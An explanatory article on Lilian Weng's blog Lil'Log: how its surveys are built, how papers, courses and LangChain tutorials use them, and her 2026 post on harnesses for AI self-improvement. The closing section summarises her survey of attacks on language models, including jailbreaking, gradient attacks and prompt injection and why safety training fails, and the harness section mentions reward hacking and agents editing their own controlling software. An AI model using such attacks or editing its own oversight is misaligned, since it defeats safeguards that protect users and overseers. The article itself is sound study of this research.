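# The reception and influence of Lil'Log in machine learning and AI safety

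## What is Lil'Log, and what do readers value in how it is written?

Lil'Log is a technical blog about machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Lilian Weng, an AI researcher at OpenAI (the company that makes ChatGPT), started it in 2017 and writes it alone. Most posts are long surveys that organise and explain many research papers on one subject, such as language model design, image generation, or the ways people get round a chatbot's safety training. Most have a listed reading time of 20 to 45 minutes. On the home page, Weng still describes the posts as learning notes, and jokes that readers can tell from the grammar mistakes how much ChatGPT was involved.

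Weng explained why she started the blog in *The power of continuous learning* (2022), an interview on OpenAI's website. She had come fairly late to deep learning and thought of herself as a "newbie". She was reading so many papers that she could no longer keep them in order, so she began the blog to organise them. She also used it to test her understanding, since she holds that the best way to learn something is to make sure you can teach it correctly and clearly. She did not expect it to become popular, and felt honoured when readers emailed their thanks or told her in person how much they had learned. This origin probably explains much of the blog's form, since someone organising her own reading wants each paper in its place, with the formula written out and the link close by, and has little need to tie a post to the news.

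Some of the blog's subjects come from Weng's jobs. She told OpenAI that she spent her first two and a half years there on the robotics team, which taught a human-like robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. The team used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error, for a reward) in a heavily randomized simulation, with no real-world training data. From the start of 2021 she led applied research, where she was proudest of work on language model safety: tests of whether a model tends to produce hateful, sexual or violent text, and a classifier to catch such text. She published her post on reducing toxicity in language models that March. She opens her October 2023 post on jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce output its developer trained it to refuse, by mentioning her team's work on safe default behaviour.

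She later co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. In July 2026 she left the lab and rejoined OpenAI within days to work on recursive self-improvement, which means repeatedly using AI systems to build better ones (Constantin, 2026, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*). The blog has continued through these moves, with a post that same month on harnesses, the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools and memory.

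### How a post is put together

Weng's *The Transformer Family Version 2.0*, from January 2023, is a good specimen. Its subject is the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all large language models, and the many attempts to improve on it. Before explaining anything Weng sets out a table of notation, eighteen rows long. *L* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the input, *d* is the length of the list of numbers that stands for each token, and *X* is the matrix with *L* rows and *d* columns that results. With the symbols fixed, she can write the central operation, attention, in one line:

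attn(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The model multiplies *X* by three learned matrices to get the queries *Q*, the keys *K* and the values *V*, each with one row per token. QKᵀ contains a score for how relevant each token is to every token in the text. Dividing by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in each key, keeps the scores from growing too large. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and multiplying by *V* gives each token a weighted average of the values of the tokens it attends to. Researchers call this self-attention because the queries, keys and values all come from the same text.

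Every token gets a score against every other, so *L* tokens need *L*² scores. Doubling a text from 1,000 tokens to 2,000 raises the number of scores from one million to four million. Much of the post describes ways to avoid computing that many. Weng groups the methods by the problem they address, so papers from different years and laboratories appear together.

| Group in the post | Trouble with the original design | One remedy Weng describes |
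| --- | --- | --- |
| Longer context | The model handles text in fixed segments and carries nothing from one to the next | Transformer-XL keeps its internal states from the previous segment and attends to those as well |
| Adaptive modelling | Easy and hard tokens get the same amount of computation | The Depth-Adaptive Transformer stops work on an easy token after fewer layers |
| Efficient attention | Time and memory grow with *L*² | Linformer compresses the keys and values to a much smaller number of rows, so that cost grows only in line with *L* |
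| Reinforcement learning | Training is hard to keep stable | Gated Transformer-XL adds gates that at first pass the input through almost unchanged |

The shared notation is most useful when two methods are similar. DA-Transformer and ALiBi are both meant to help a model handle longer texts than it saw in training, and both adjust attention scores according to the distance between tokens. DA-Transformer multiplies each score by a learned function of the distance. ALiBi subtracts the distance times a constant, which is fixed in advance and differs for each attention head. With eight heads, the constants halve from 1/2 to 1/256. The score for a token ten places back therefore falls by 5 in the first head and about 0.04 in the last, so the first head attends mainly to nearby tokens while the last can attend to nearly the whole text. Someone reading the two original papers would have to translate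 between two sets of symbols before seeing that the methods differ only in whether they multiply or subtract, and in whether the adjustment is learned or fixed.

Weng gives the authors, year and a link where she mentions each method. Many of the figures are diagrams from the papers, with the source credited in the caption. For some papers, she also briefly lists what the experiments found. For the Memorizing Transformer, for example, she notes that a small model with an external memory of 8,000 tokens predicted text as well as an ordinary transformer with five times as many trainable parameters.

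The 2023 post has 33 numbered references, up from 12 in the 2020 post it replaces. Weng describes the new version as a superset of the old one at about twice the length, and the estimated reading time rose from 25 minutes to about 45. The reorganisation matters more than the extra length, because it turned something much closer to reading notes into a classification of the field. Most section headings in 2020 named a single model, while the 2023 headings name families, such as low-rank attention or context memory, with several models under each.

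### Dates, corrections and the citation block

Every post has a date and an estimated reading time, and when Weng changes an old post, she usually adds a dated note at the top. Her January 2019 post on language models has six of these notes, the first recording the addition of GPT-2 two weeks after publication and the last dated November 2021. She added a section on model architecture to her 2021 post on diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, nearly three years after publishing it. A note at the top of the 2020 transformer post now directs readers to its replacement, and a note on a post about training large models across many processors directs them to a shorter, upgraded version that Weng and a colleague wrote for OpenAI's blog.

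Weng also thanks people who helped with her posts. She credits John Schulman, a well-known reinforcement learning researcher, with feedback and direct edits on her May 2025 post about why models benefit from time to think, and Ian Kivlichan with pointers and feedback on a post about human-made training data.

The transformer post has a citation block at the bottom for readers who want to cite it. Weng gives the reference as a plain sentence with author, date, title and web address, and again in BibTeX, the format that the typesetting system LaTeX uses for bibliographies. In the BibTeX version, she classes the post as an "article" and enters the blog's domain as the journal name, so in a finished bibliography it looks much like a journal paper.

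The drawback of this convenience is that Weng may double the length of a post after someone has cited it, whereas a journal article stays the same once published. The update notes help, because a later reader can at least see that something changed and roughly what. The blog's address has also changed. The citation block on the 2020 post gives the earlier address, and Weng has marked that version deprecated in the old code repository, *Lilian's Blog*.

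### What readers have singled out

Named readers have praised the blog more often than they have said why they like it. The *Lil'Log* page on upcarta, a site that collects recommendations, lists four people who recommended the blog on Twitter in 2022. Three of them, including the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault and Dan Turkel, were answering a question about their favourite machine learning blogs or newsletters. The fourth, the software entrepreneur Suhail Doshi, called it a great AI blog. These recommendations show goodwill towards the blog but have little to do with its notation tables.

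At least two bloggers have borrowed directly from Lil'Log. One, writing a tutorial on running transformers locally, tried to keep the notation consistent with Weng's 2023 post. The other adopted the blog's visual theme as a tribute and described her articles as well researched. The borrowed notation is better evidence of what readers value, since it suggests that working readers find the notation worth keeping even though it is the feature most likely to put off casual visitors.

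The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR, 2021), one of the field's main conferences, lists Weng as an invited speaker at a workshop called "Beyond Static Papers: Rethinking How We Share Scientific Understanding in ML". The listing has no abstract, but given the workshop's subject, she was probably invited because of the blog rather than her work on the robot hand.

### Objections to an unreviewed survey

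Four objections follow from how Weng makes the blog. They are inferences from its format and do not come from a named critic, although Weng's correction notes provide some of the evidence.

Weng alone chooses what goes into Lil'Log, and she wrote many of the posts while working for a company whose models, including GPT-3, appear in the surveys. She often states the limits of what she covers. She says at the start of a 2022 post on models that handle both images and text that she will follow only one approach, and in the transformer post she refers readers to a separate academic survey of efficient transformers. Having a single author also makes it easier to keep one notation across 33 references. Still, readers cannot tell from a post alone what she left out.

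The lack of formal peer review is a more serious problem, because mistakes get published. In July 2019 Weng corrected a June 2018 post in which she had misapplied the term "self-attention" to a paper that did something else. Her 2020 transformer post gave BERT, a language model from Google, as an example of a decoder-only model, which produces text one token at a time. BERT is encoder-only, meaning that it takes in a whole passage at once. The 2023 version corrects this but contains another mistake. It introduces rotary position embedding, a way of encoding each token's position, as a rotation of the keys and *values*, while the formula a few paragraphs later correctly rotates the keys and *queries*. This won't mislead an expert, but a beginner who writes code from the first description will implement the method incorrectly.

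The reply is that Weng publishes dated corrections, and that people like Schulman do some of a referee's work before a post goes out. Peer-reviewed papers contain errors too. I think this reply works well for errors that somebody notices but is weak for the rest, because no one is responsible for finding them.

Of the 33 references in the transformer post, 19 name a conference or journal, 7 point to a preprint (a paper made public before or without peer review) and 7 give only a year. The charge of heavy reliance on preprints is therefore only partly fair to this post, though a post on another subject might give a different count. Waiting for the reviewed version would also make a survey late. ALiBi, for example, was in circulation in 2021 but reached its conference in 2022. A greater concern is that Weng mostly passes on the results each paper reported and seldom discusses whether anyone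 else has reproduced them, which publication at a conference does not guarantee.

Newcomers will first object that the posts are dense. The transformer post has eighteen rows of symbols before its first explanation of attention, and it cites 33 references in a 45-minute read, which leaves less than a minute and a half for each, including formulas. Weng makes some allowances by starting that post's explanation with the definition of attention, linking to older posts for what she skips, and marking an earlier post as required reading at the top of her April 2024 post on video generation. These help readers who already know linear algebra and have some experience with neural networks. They help much less for readers without either, who would do better to learn the basics elsewhere and come back to Lil'Log to look things up.

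## How did a blog come to be cited in research papers?

In June 2023 Weng published "LLM Powered Autonomous Agents", a survey post about programs in which a large language model (LLM) plans a task and uses other software to carry it out. Researchers have since cited it in papers on subjects as different as alloy design and network security. The post is a useful test of the blog's influence because it contains one simple scheme. A reader can look for that scheme in later papers and check their reference lists to see whom the researchers credited for it.

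### The scheme, and a ticket to Beijing

Weng puts the language model, which she calls the agent's "brain", at the centre of the scheme, with planning, memory and tool use around it.

Planning covers breaking a large task into smaller goals and reviewing past steps to correct mistakes. Weng divides memory into short-term and long-term. Short-term memory is what the model can pick up from its current input, including its instructions and the conversation so far, and is limited by the model's maximum input length. Long-term memory is stored in an outside database, which usually represents each piece of text as a list of numbers so that the agent can quickly find the pieces closest in meaning to what it needs. Tool use means sending requests to other programs for things the model did not learn in training, such as current news, the result of running code or a company's private records.

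Li, Wu and Tan (2025), in *A Plan Reuse Mechanism for LLM-Driven Agent*, give an example that shows the parts at work. A user asks a phone assistant to book a ticket from Hefei to Beijing for the day after tomorrow. The model first writes a plan:

1. Work out the date.
2. Check the weather.
3. Look up flights and their prices.
4. Look up trains and their prices.
5. Compare the two sets of prices.
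6. Check the user's calendar.
7. Recommend a trip, given all of this and the user's preferences.

The agent plans by writing this list. Its tools are phone apps and online services for steps 1 to 4 and step 6, and a code interpreter for step 5. The preferences come from memory (long-term memory in Weng's terms, if the user expressed them on an earlier day). Short-term memory holds the request, the plan and the results so far. Without it, the model would have no prices to compare in step 5. The other half of planning is noticing errors and changing course, which Weng counted in 2023 among the things language models did badly. The agent didn't need to do this here, but it would have if the flight search had failed because it sent the date in the wrong format.

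Treating the parts separately has practical uses. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 took about 25 seconds to produce the plan alone, and that about 30% of requests to such assistants repeat or resemble earlier ones. A request for a ticket from Changsha to Shanghai needs a new answer but the same seven steps as an earlier request for a ticket between other cities. They therefore built a system that stores the plan and swaps in the new cities and date. They estimate that it cuts planning time for 2,644 test requests from about 84,000 seconds to about 5,800.

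### Whom the later papers credit

Li and colleagues' paper is one of four from 2025 and 2026 that describe agents in terms close to Weng's. *Language Models for Materials Discovery and Sustainability* (2025) reviews how language models can help scientists design alloys and other materials. *SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes security measures for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. *FaceOracle* (Kabbani, Raja and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that helps passport officials judge whether a face photo meets international standards.

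| Paper | Parts of an agent, besides the model | Credit for the parts | What the paper cites Weng for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Language Models for Materials Discovery and Sustainability* | Planning, memory, tool use | Weng | The scheme and its diagram |
| Li and colleagues | Planning, memory, tool use | A 2024 journal survey | A name for personal assistants that run on language models |
| Hou and colleagues | Planning, memory, tools, execution | Two other surveys from 2024 | General statements about what agents can do |
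| Kabbani and colleagues | Planning, memory, tools | The same journal survey that Li and colleagues credit | Nothing |

Only the materials review credits the scheme itself to Weng, and it follows her post closely. Weng calls building agents "a cool concept"; the review calls it "an intriguing concept" and then lists the same three demonstration programs in the same order. It also reproduces her diagram, with permission.

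The journal survey in the table is *A Survey on Large Language Model Based Autonomous Agents* (2024), by Lei Wang, Chen Ma, Xueyang Feng and colleagues. Li and colleagues credit it with an equation that defines an agent as the sum of a language model, memory, planning and tool use. The credit is odd because these parts match Weng's scheme better than the one Wang and colleagues are known for, which has a different set of four. The term Li and colleagues do cite Weng for fits her post loosely, since she writes about agents in general, not personal assistants.

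Hou and colleagues use the title of Weng's post as a section heading and cite the post for the statement that agents can understand their surroundings, make decisions and act. They also list it among their sources for the claim that attackers could compromise a Model Context Protocol server. This citation is almost certainly a mistake, because the AI company Anthropic introduced the protocol at the end of 2024, more than a year after Weng wrote the post.

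Kabbani and colleagues do not list Weng in their references, but their wording is the closest to hers. Both texts describe the model as functioning "as the agent's brain". Both then discuss sensory, short-term and long-term memory in humans, and describe short-term memory as holding the information "we are currently aware of". The phrases probably come from the post, perhaps through another text that had already borrowed them.

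### Rival schemes

Wang and colleagues divide an agent into profile, memory, planning and action. The profile sets the agent's role, such as doctor or software tester. Action turns the agent's decisions into results. Within months of Weng's post, *Large Language Models Illuminate a Progressive Pathway to Artificial Healthcare Assistant* (Yuan, Bao and colleagues, 2023) used the same four components to describe a medical agent. Other researchers prefer a shorter list of memory, planning and execution.

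The schemes differ most in how they describe the agent's effect on the world. Tool use is narrower than action, because an agent that answers a question or speaks to another agent acts without calling an outside program. Hou and colleagues keep tools and add execution, a module that decides when to use a tool and sends the result back to memory. In Weng's version, the language model does this, so execution needs no separate component.

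A profile matters most when several agents work together and need different roles. Weng's post reprints the instructions that AutoGPT, one of the demonstration programs, gives its model, and they begin with a name and a description of the AI. But she did not make the profile a separate part of her scheme. For a single assistant that books tickets, separating it makes little difference, and the materials review simply prints Weng's diagram and Wang and colleagues' one after the other.

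### What was new in Weng's version

AutoGPT's instructions also show that much of the scheme existed before the post. They tell the model to save important information to files because its short-term memory is short. They also list long-term memory management among its resources, offer twenty commands, including a web search, and require each reply to contain a plan and self-criticism. The papers Weng surveys contain the same elements. MRKL, a 2022 design, uses a language model to route questions to specialist programs such as a calculator. Generative Agents, an experiment from April 2023, gives 25 simulated characters memory, planning and a way to reflect on their experiences.

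Weng's contribution was to group these elements under a few names and draw them in one diagram. She also matched each kind of human memory to a piece of software. Matching short-term memory to the model's current input seems to be her own idea, since she introduces it with "I would consider". She thanks ChatGPT for helping her draft the memory section and lists a conversation with it among her references.

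The comparison is also loose, so people apply it differently. Weng matches sensory memory to the numerical form in which a model takes in text or images, and long-term memory to the outside database. Kabbani and colleagues treat the user's latest question as sensory memory, and count both the database and what the model learned in training as long-term memory. Either version works for organising a program, but neither is evidence about how language models or brains work. A paper that needs such evidence should cite psychologists, as Kabbani and colleagues do for the three kinds of memory.

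### Why cite a blog?

Timing probably explains a good deal. Of the post's 21 references, 16 are research papers, and five of those were published in April 2023. A researcher who needed to explain agents that summer had few overviews to choose from, and Weng's included a clear diagram and a citation ready to copy. Researchers who learned the subject from the post should also cite it, whatever kind of publication it is.

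By 2025 the timing no longer mattered, because Wang and colleagues' survey had appeared in a journal. Two of the four papers in the table cite that survey as their source for the parts of an agent, so some researchers may prefer a journal article when one is available.

Some direct evidence on how researchers regard blogs comes from another field, software engineering. In *Practitioner—generated blog posts as evidence for software engineering research*, Rainer and Williams (2020) surveyed researchers in that field about blog posts in which programmers describe their work. Such posts are grey literature, meaning sources outside peer-reviewed publishing. In February and March 2018 they invited 138 members of two conferences' programme committees, and 44 completed the survey. The respondents had an average of 16 years of research experience.

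The respondents rated the credibility of such posts in general at a mean of 2.7 on a scale from 0 to 5, and nobody gave a 5. Rainer and Williams point out that a 3, the most common answer, may have been the safest reply to a question about millions of very different posts. One other respondent gave blogs a 0 and commented that if researchers started trusting them, "we might as well stop doing scientific research", but Rainer and Williams excluded this person from the calculations for apparently misreading the questions.

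The respondents also rated nine criteria for judging a post. The figures below are shares of the highest possible total.

| Criterion | Share of possible points |
| --- | --- |
| Reports empirical data | 80% |
| Reasoning | 79% |
| Clear writing | 75% |
| Reports how the data were collected | 75% |
| Reports professional experience | 73% |
| Cites research | 70% |
| Cites other practitioners | 63% |
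| Fits the views of people who influence the reader | 48% |
| Fits the reader's own beliefs | 44% |

The top few are too close together for their order to mean much in a sample of this size. Of the researchers who found blogs more credible, 71% called reasoning extremely important, compared with 31% of those who gave blogs middling credibility scores.

These results apply only loosely to Lil'Log. A programmer's post is testimony that readers often cannot check. Weng links to her sources, so readers can look up the data and methods and mainly have to trust her selection and summary. She does well on citing research, but the respondents ranked that only sixth. The survey also reached few people, all in one discipline, and took place more than five years before the agents post.

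Rainer and Williams reprint a checklist for grey literature, from a 2018 paper by Garousi and colleagues, that fits the agents post better. The post does well on the author's expertise, a clear date and links to related work, but badly on method, because Weng does not explain how she chose the papers. The checklist also covers vested interests, and Weng names two of her employer's products, ChatGPT plugins and function calling, as good examples of tool use working in practice. They were obvious examples in June 2023, but a journal would normally have required her to declare the connection.

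### Why the citations are hard to count

No dependable citation count exists for the agents post or for any other post on the blog. Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar count citations by matching entries in reference lists, which works best when a paper has a fixed title, a journal and a permanent identifier. A blog post has no such identifier, and people cite it in different ways. Hou and colleagues give the blog's domain as if it were a journal, while Li and colleagues give only the title and web address. Weng herself writes the title with a hyphen in her suggested reference and without one on the blog's front page. An index may therefore split one post into several entries or miss some citations. Matching is harder still because the blog has changed address and Weng has replaced old posts.

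Even a perfect citation count would be a poor measure of influence. It would include Hou and colleagues' citation about a protocol that did not yet exist, but leave out Kabbani and colleagues' paper and uses outside research, such as the documentation of the programming toolkit LangChain, which loads the post as sample text.

### Does the survey take credit from the original papers?

A researcher who cites Weng for the idea that agents should break tasks into steps gives no credit to the people who tested it. Citations affect hiring and funding, so losing credit can matter, especially to junior researchers. For example, *Language Models for Materials Discovery and Sustainability* cites only Weng in its summary of planning, memory and tool use, and the summary names none of the papers she took the methods from.

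Surveys in journals have the same effect, so the objection isn't specific to blogs. Weng also links to the original papers, so anyone who cites her can credit them. Two of these four papers, by Li and colleagues and by Kabbani and colleagues, credit a journal survey for a scheme that looks like Weng's, so among the four, her post seems to have lost credit at least as often as it took it. But these papers stand out for their similar language, so four of them can't show how common either pattern is.

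Researchers can fix this by citing the survey for its organisation and the original papers for their findings. Hou and colleagues come close to this in their introduction, where they cite Weng's post in one citation with the papers on chain-of-thought prompting, Tree of Thoughts and Reflexion, three methods she explains under planning.

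## Who recommends, teaches and uses Lil'Log?

Most people who read about machine learning never publish a paper, so reference lists don't show what they read. They are more likely to come across Lil'Log in a university course, through a recommendation or in a software tutorial. These routes involve very different amounts of reading. A lecturer who assigns a post has presumably read it and expects students to read it too, while an engineer can run a tutorial that downloads a whole post without reading any of it.

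### University courses

The clearest case of assigned reading comes from the University of Maryland. The schedule for its course on language models, *CMSC 848O, Spring 2025* (2025), lists Weng's post on prompt engineering as the reading for a week 4 session on using the models. Prompt engineering means wording a model's instructions to get better output without changing the model. The schedule marks some readings as optional, but not Weng's post. The other readings not marked optional are all research papers, technical reports or textbook chapters. The only other blog post, an easy introduction to attention, is optional. Maryland may have made an exception because researchers had spread their findings on prompting over many papers, each about one technique, and a survey post lets students read about them in one sitting.

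R4DS's study-group slides, *From Prompt Engineering by Lilian Weng*, give some idea of what learners take from this post. They begin with zero-shot prompting, in which the user gives the model only the task, and few-shot prompting, in which the user adds good examples. A zero-shot prompt for sorting film reviews into positive and negative would contain the instruction and the new review. A few-shot prompt would first show several correctly labelled reviews. The slides then cover methods that replace some of the words with numbers. A program puts a few adjustable lists of numbers in front of the input, in the form the model uses internally for tokens, and changes them in small steps to make the desired output more probable. Anyone with a chatbot can try few-shot prompting, but adjusting the numbers requires access to the model's internals and some calculus.

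Other lecturers offer Lil'Log as background, mostly for diffusion models. Sung (2025) lists Weng's "What are Diffusion Models?" among the useful resources for *CS492(C): Diffusion and Flow Models*, a course at KAIST in South Korea, and had listed it the year before for *CS492(D): Diffusion Models and Their Applications*. The same post is one of seven tutorials in *Course Resources*, a reading list for a Carnegie Mellon course. The calendar for a course on generative models at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign includes "Lilian's blog" under a lecture on flow models, a related technique. The entry gives no surname or title, but is almost certainly a reference to Weng's blog.

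| Course | Term | Post | Status | Where the page is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UMD, CMSC 848O | Spring 2025 | Prompt engineering | Assigned | University site |
| Sung, CS492(D) | Fall 2024 | "What are Diffusion Models?" | Useful resource | Lecturer's own site |
| Sung, CS492(C) | Fall 2025 | "What are Diffusion Models?" | Useful resource | University site |
| *Course Resources*, Carnegie Mellon | Spring 2026 | "What are Diffusion Models?" | Listed tutorial | Personal site |
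| UIUC, generative models | Spring 2026 | Not named | Additional reading | Notion, a note-sharing service |

The pages outside the university sites still seem to be working course pages. The Illinois calendar, for example, has homework, quizzes and exam dates.

Lecturers do not seem to keep Weng's posts optional simply because they are blog posts. The UIUC calendar marks each reading as "must read" or "additional", and its must-reads include a blog post on diffusion by Yang Song, who helped develop the method the post explains, and four chapters of an online tutorial by Calvin Luo. Song and Luo also appear next to Weng in the KAIST and Carnegie Mellon lists. Weng's post is therefore one of a small group of standard introductions to diffusion, and a lecturer who wants to require one has good alternatives.

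Sung expects students to have a solid background in machine learning and deep learning, which suits posts as dense as Weng's. None of the pages shows how many students opened the link. A handful of courses that list Weng also can't show how common such listings are, because the courses that leave her out are much harder to count.

### Recommendations from engineers

The software engineer Simon Willison linked to the prompt engineering post in March 2023, well before Maryland assigned it. In a short note titled *Prompt Engineering*, one of many he publishes about things worth reading, he called the post an "extremely detailed introduction" to the field and added that Weng led applied research at OpenAI. Weng's job gave readers a second reason to click, because OpenAI had recently released ChatGPT and many people wanted to know how its staff thought about prompts.

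A recommendation's value as evidence depends on how it came about. Willison chose and described a single post. Most of the Twitter recommendations that upcarta collected were answers to a question about favourite blogs, and people tend to answer such questions with names they already remember. Neither kind of recommendation compares Lil'Log with its rivals by a fixed standard, and people who gave up on a post seldom say so publicly.

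*Course Resources* is more specific than either, praising the diffusion post's "clear explanations and intuitive visualizations". Weng wrote the explanations herself, but some of the visualizations are diagrams she reproduced from other researchers.

### Sample text for software tutorials

Many engineers meet Weng's writing as test data. LangChain's tutorials teach retrieval, which means fetching relevant text and giving it to a model so that it can answer from it. In its Python tutorial, LangChain shows how to build a program that answers questions about a web page, and the page is Weng's "LLM Powered Autonomous Agents". The program works in five steps:

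1. It downloads the post and keeps only the title, header and main text.
2. It cuts the text into chunks.
3. It stores the chunks as lists of numbers, like the long-term memory in Weng's agents scheme.
4. When a user asks a question, it finds the chunks closest in meaning.
5. It sends the question and those chunks to a language model, which writes the answer.

All this takes about 40 lines of code, which an engineer can copy. The post is 43,047 characters long, so if the program cuts it into chunks of 1,000 characters and fetches four for each question, the model receives less than a tenth of it. The engineer may look only at the answer, to check that the code works.

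A LangChain JavaScript guide was using the agents post by May 2024, and LangChain's JavaScript retrieval tutorial still used it in June 2026. LangChain also wrote a tutorial for LangGraph, its software for building agents, that loads three posts from "Lilian Weng's excellent blog", on reward hacking, hallucination and video generation. The tutorial describes them as three of her most recent posts, so LangChain seems to have chosen them more for their dates than their subjects. It still used them in August 2025, after Weng had published a newer post.

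An engineer who follows these tutorials will at least see Weng's name, and probably some of her sentences. In the JavaScript version of the LangGraph tutorial, LangChain has the engineer test the search tool with the query "types of reward hacking", which should return passages from her post. Some engineers will read the rest of the post. Others will use the tutorial as intended and replace her post with their own company's documents as soon as the code runs.

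This exposure also depends on LangChain, which can change its example at any time. In another version of the Python tutorial, LangChain uses its own documentation as the sample text. Weng's posts suit the exercise because they are long, public, cleanly laid out and on a subject that LangChain's users care about, but plenty of other pages would work too.

A Chinese translation of the LangGraph tutorial keeps the praise for Weng's "excellent blog", but the three posts it loads are the English originals. A Chinese-language aggregator also reposted her July 2026 post in English, with Chinese headings and an automatic summary. Engineers in China can therefore find the blog through Chinese pages, as Sung's students in South Korea can through their course, but the posts they reach are in English. A translated post would be better evidence of a readership in another language, since someone would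 have had to think it worth translating.

### The harness post of July 2026

The July 2026 post, *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (Weng, 2026), offers a chance to see how the blog's audience responds to new work. In it, Weng considers how AI systems might come to improve themselves. She thinks they are unlikely to start by directly rewriting their own weights, the learned numbers inside a model. In the near term, she expects them to improve the harness, the software around the model. Good harnesses would then help automate the research that produces better models, and better models would keep the harnesses from becoming too complicated. She thinks models may eventually absorb many of these improvements but will still need a connection to outside tools and information.

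She also revises her 2023 agent scheme in passing, making action a separate part. She now describes early agent designs as a language model plus memory, tools, planning and action. A harness adds workflow design, evaluation, permission controls and a lasting record of the work.

One of her better pieces of evidence is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system in which a coding agent edits its own harness while the model stays the same. The system starts with one agent and builds up a pool. In each round it picks a parent, favouring agents that score well and have produced few new agents. The parent reads the log of its own test results and rewrites part of its code to make a new agent, which joins the pool if it does well enough. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model, the score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot,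 another coding test. The model was old by July 2026, but the comparison still shows how much a better harness can raise a model's scores.

The Self-Taught Optimizer, from 2023, shows the limits. It starts with an "improver", a program that takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, and asks a language model for something better. The researchers then gave the improver its own code to work on:

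Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁; M)

Here *M* is the language model, *û* is the average score an improver achieves over a set of tasks, and each improver *I* produces the next one. Average results went up over successive rounds with GPT-4 but down with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Weng concludes that the loop also needs a model capable of improving the mechanism.

Weng is more critical of her sources here than in the transformer post. SIA, a 2026 system, chooses in each round whether to update the harness or the model's weights. She calls this direction interesting but considers the evidence provisional, because the baselines are weak and the model doing the tasks is much weaker than the ones directing it. She also worries about letting a program edit the software that controls it, and wants permissions and evaluation kept outside the program's control.

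### How readers received it

Much of the early attention went to a shorter version of the argument. In the announcement on X, Weng (2026) gave her forecast about harnesses in a few sentences, without the warnings about permissions and evaluation. *Lilian Weng summarizes 35 papers on Harness Engineering for RSI* (2026), an item in Latent Space's newsletter for AI engineers, quoted a sentence from that announcement. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. The item covers the design patterns and the research on improving harnesses, but leaves out Weng's section on unsolved problems, where she discusses reward hacking and the need for human oversight.

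The figure of 35 papers matches the length of Weng's reference list, but she summarises fewer than that. The list includes I. J. Good's 1965 paper and a 2008 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, both cited for the history of the idea. Four more entries concern methods that she mentions only to set aside, and six are benchmarks that she describes briefly in an appendix. That leaves at most 23 for the main survey, which is still a lot for a post with a listed reading time of 28 minutes.

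Latent Space gave the post a friendly review. Its editors call themselves "noted Lilian Weng fans" and say they take notice whenever she publishes. They also describe the day as quiet, and would have considered leading with Meta's new image and video models if Meta had released any technical detail. They were interested partly because Weng was a co-founder of Thinking Machines. They were pleased that someone in her position took harnesses seriously, and read the post as a hint about the lab's plans. She left the lab that same month.

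According to the newsletter Latent Space, people widely described the post as moving the discussion of self-improvement from a model's weights to its harness. Its editors checked 544 Twitter accounts and 12 subreddits for that issue, so "widely" here means among people who already follow AI closely. They single out one response, a thread by the Japanese AI company Sakana that connected the post to The AI Scientist, ShinkaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. Sakana contributed to all three, and Weng discusses them in the post, so the company had an obvious reason to share it. The newsletter quotes no individual researcher's opinion of the argument. Its coverage is good evidence that the post got attention quickly, but only weak evidence that it changed any expert's mind.

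### How many people read the blog?

No audited readership figure for Lil'Log appears to be public. For the harness post, the closest measure of readership is the view count on Weng's announcement on X, which had reached 164,500 in one saved copy. X counts a view when the announcement appears on someone's screen, whether or not they follow the link, and the same person can count more than once. Weng's follower count would be a worse measure, since people may follow her for news of OpenAI or Thinking Machines and never open the blog.

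Visitor statistics from the blog itself would be better, but a simple count of page requests would overstate the number of visits, because the LangChain code requests the page each time an engineer runs it.

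## How far did its safety surveys shape newcomers' understanding?

Three of Weng's surveys cover safety problems that newcomers hear about early: attacks on chatbots, invented facts, and reward hacking, in which models cheat at their tasks. Others had written about all three before she did, so someone who describes reward hacking much as she does may never have read her. Details specific to her posts are better evidence of influence. If someone's teaching material uses a term she prefers, her selection of papers or her section headings, that person probably learned from her.

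### Attacks on language models

"Adversarial Attacks on LLMs" (Weng, 2023) defines an adversarial attack as an input that triggers a model to output something undesired. This definition covers more than jailbreaks, since it includes small wording changes that make a model misclassify a text. Weng assumes that the attacker acts only while the model is in use and cannot change its weights. She sorts attacks into five families.

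| Family | What the attacker needs | How it works, in outline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token manipulation | The model's answers | Swap a few words for near-synonyms until the model makes a mistake |
| Gradient-based attacks | The model's weights | Calculate which changes to the input will have the most effect |
| Jailbreak prompting | The model's answers | Word a request so that safety training fails to stop it |
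| Human red-teaming | The model's answers | People hunt for failures, sometimes with software to help |
| Model red-teaming | The model's answers | A second model writes the attacks |

For jailbreaks, Weng relies on a 2023 paper by Wei and colleagues, which gives two reasons why safety training fails. The first is that the model has learned both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak makes these goals conflict. The second is that safety training covered a much narrower range of text than the model learned language from, so the model may understand a request in an unusual form without treating it as one to refuse. A newcomer probably gains more from these two ideas than from anything else in the post, because they explain why fixing one jailbreak leaves room for others.

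Weng describes about half a dozen gradient-based attacks, with their formulas, but gives only one paragraph to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read. She says at the start that she will leave out attacks that extract training data or corrupt training. Her section on defences is short, and she warns that it is only an overview.

The clearest trace of the post's influence is a misreading of it. *LLM adversarial attacks 101*, a beginner's guide, lists Weng's survey first among its references and divides its section on mitigations under nearly the same two headings as hers. The first is the "saddle point problem", which Weng takes from Madry and colleagues as a neat way of stating what a robust classifier would be:

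min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here *x* is an input, *y* its correct label, θ the model's weights and *L* the size of the model's error. The attacker picks a change δ from a permitted set *S* to make the error as large as possible. The developer picks the weights that minimize this worst error, averaged over the data (E). The formula defines a goal but doesn't protect a model by itself, yet the guide lists it among mitigation strategies and describes it as balancing performance against robustness. Its author evidently worked from Weng's outline but didn't follow this part of her explanation.

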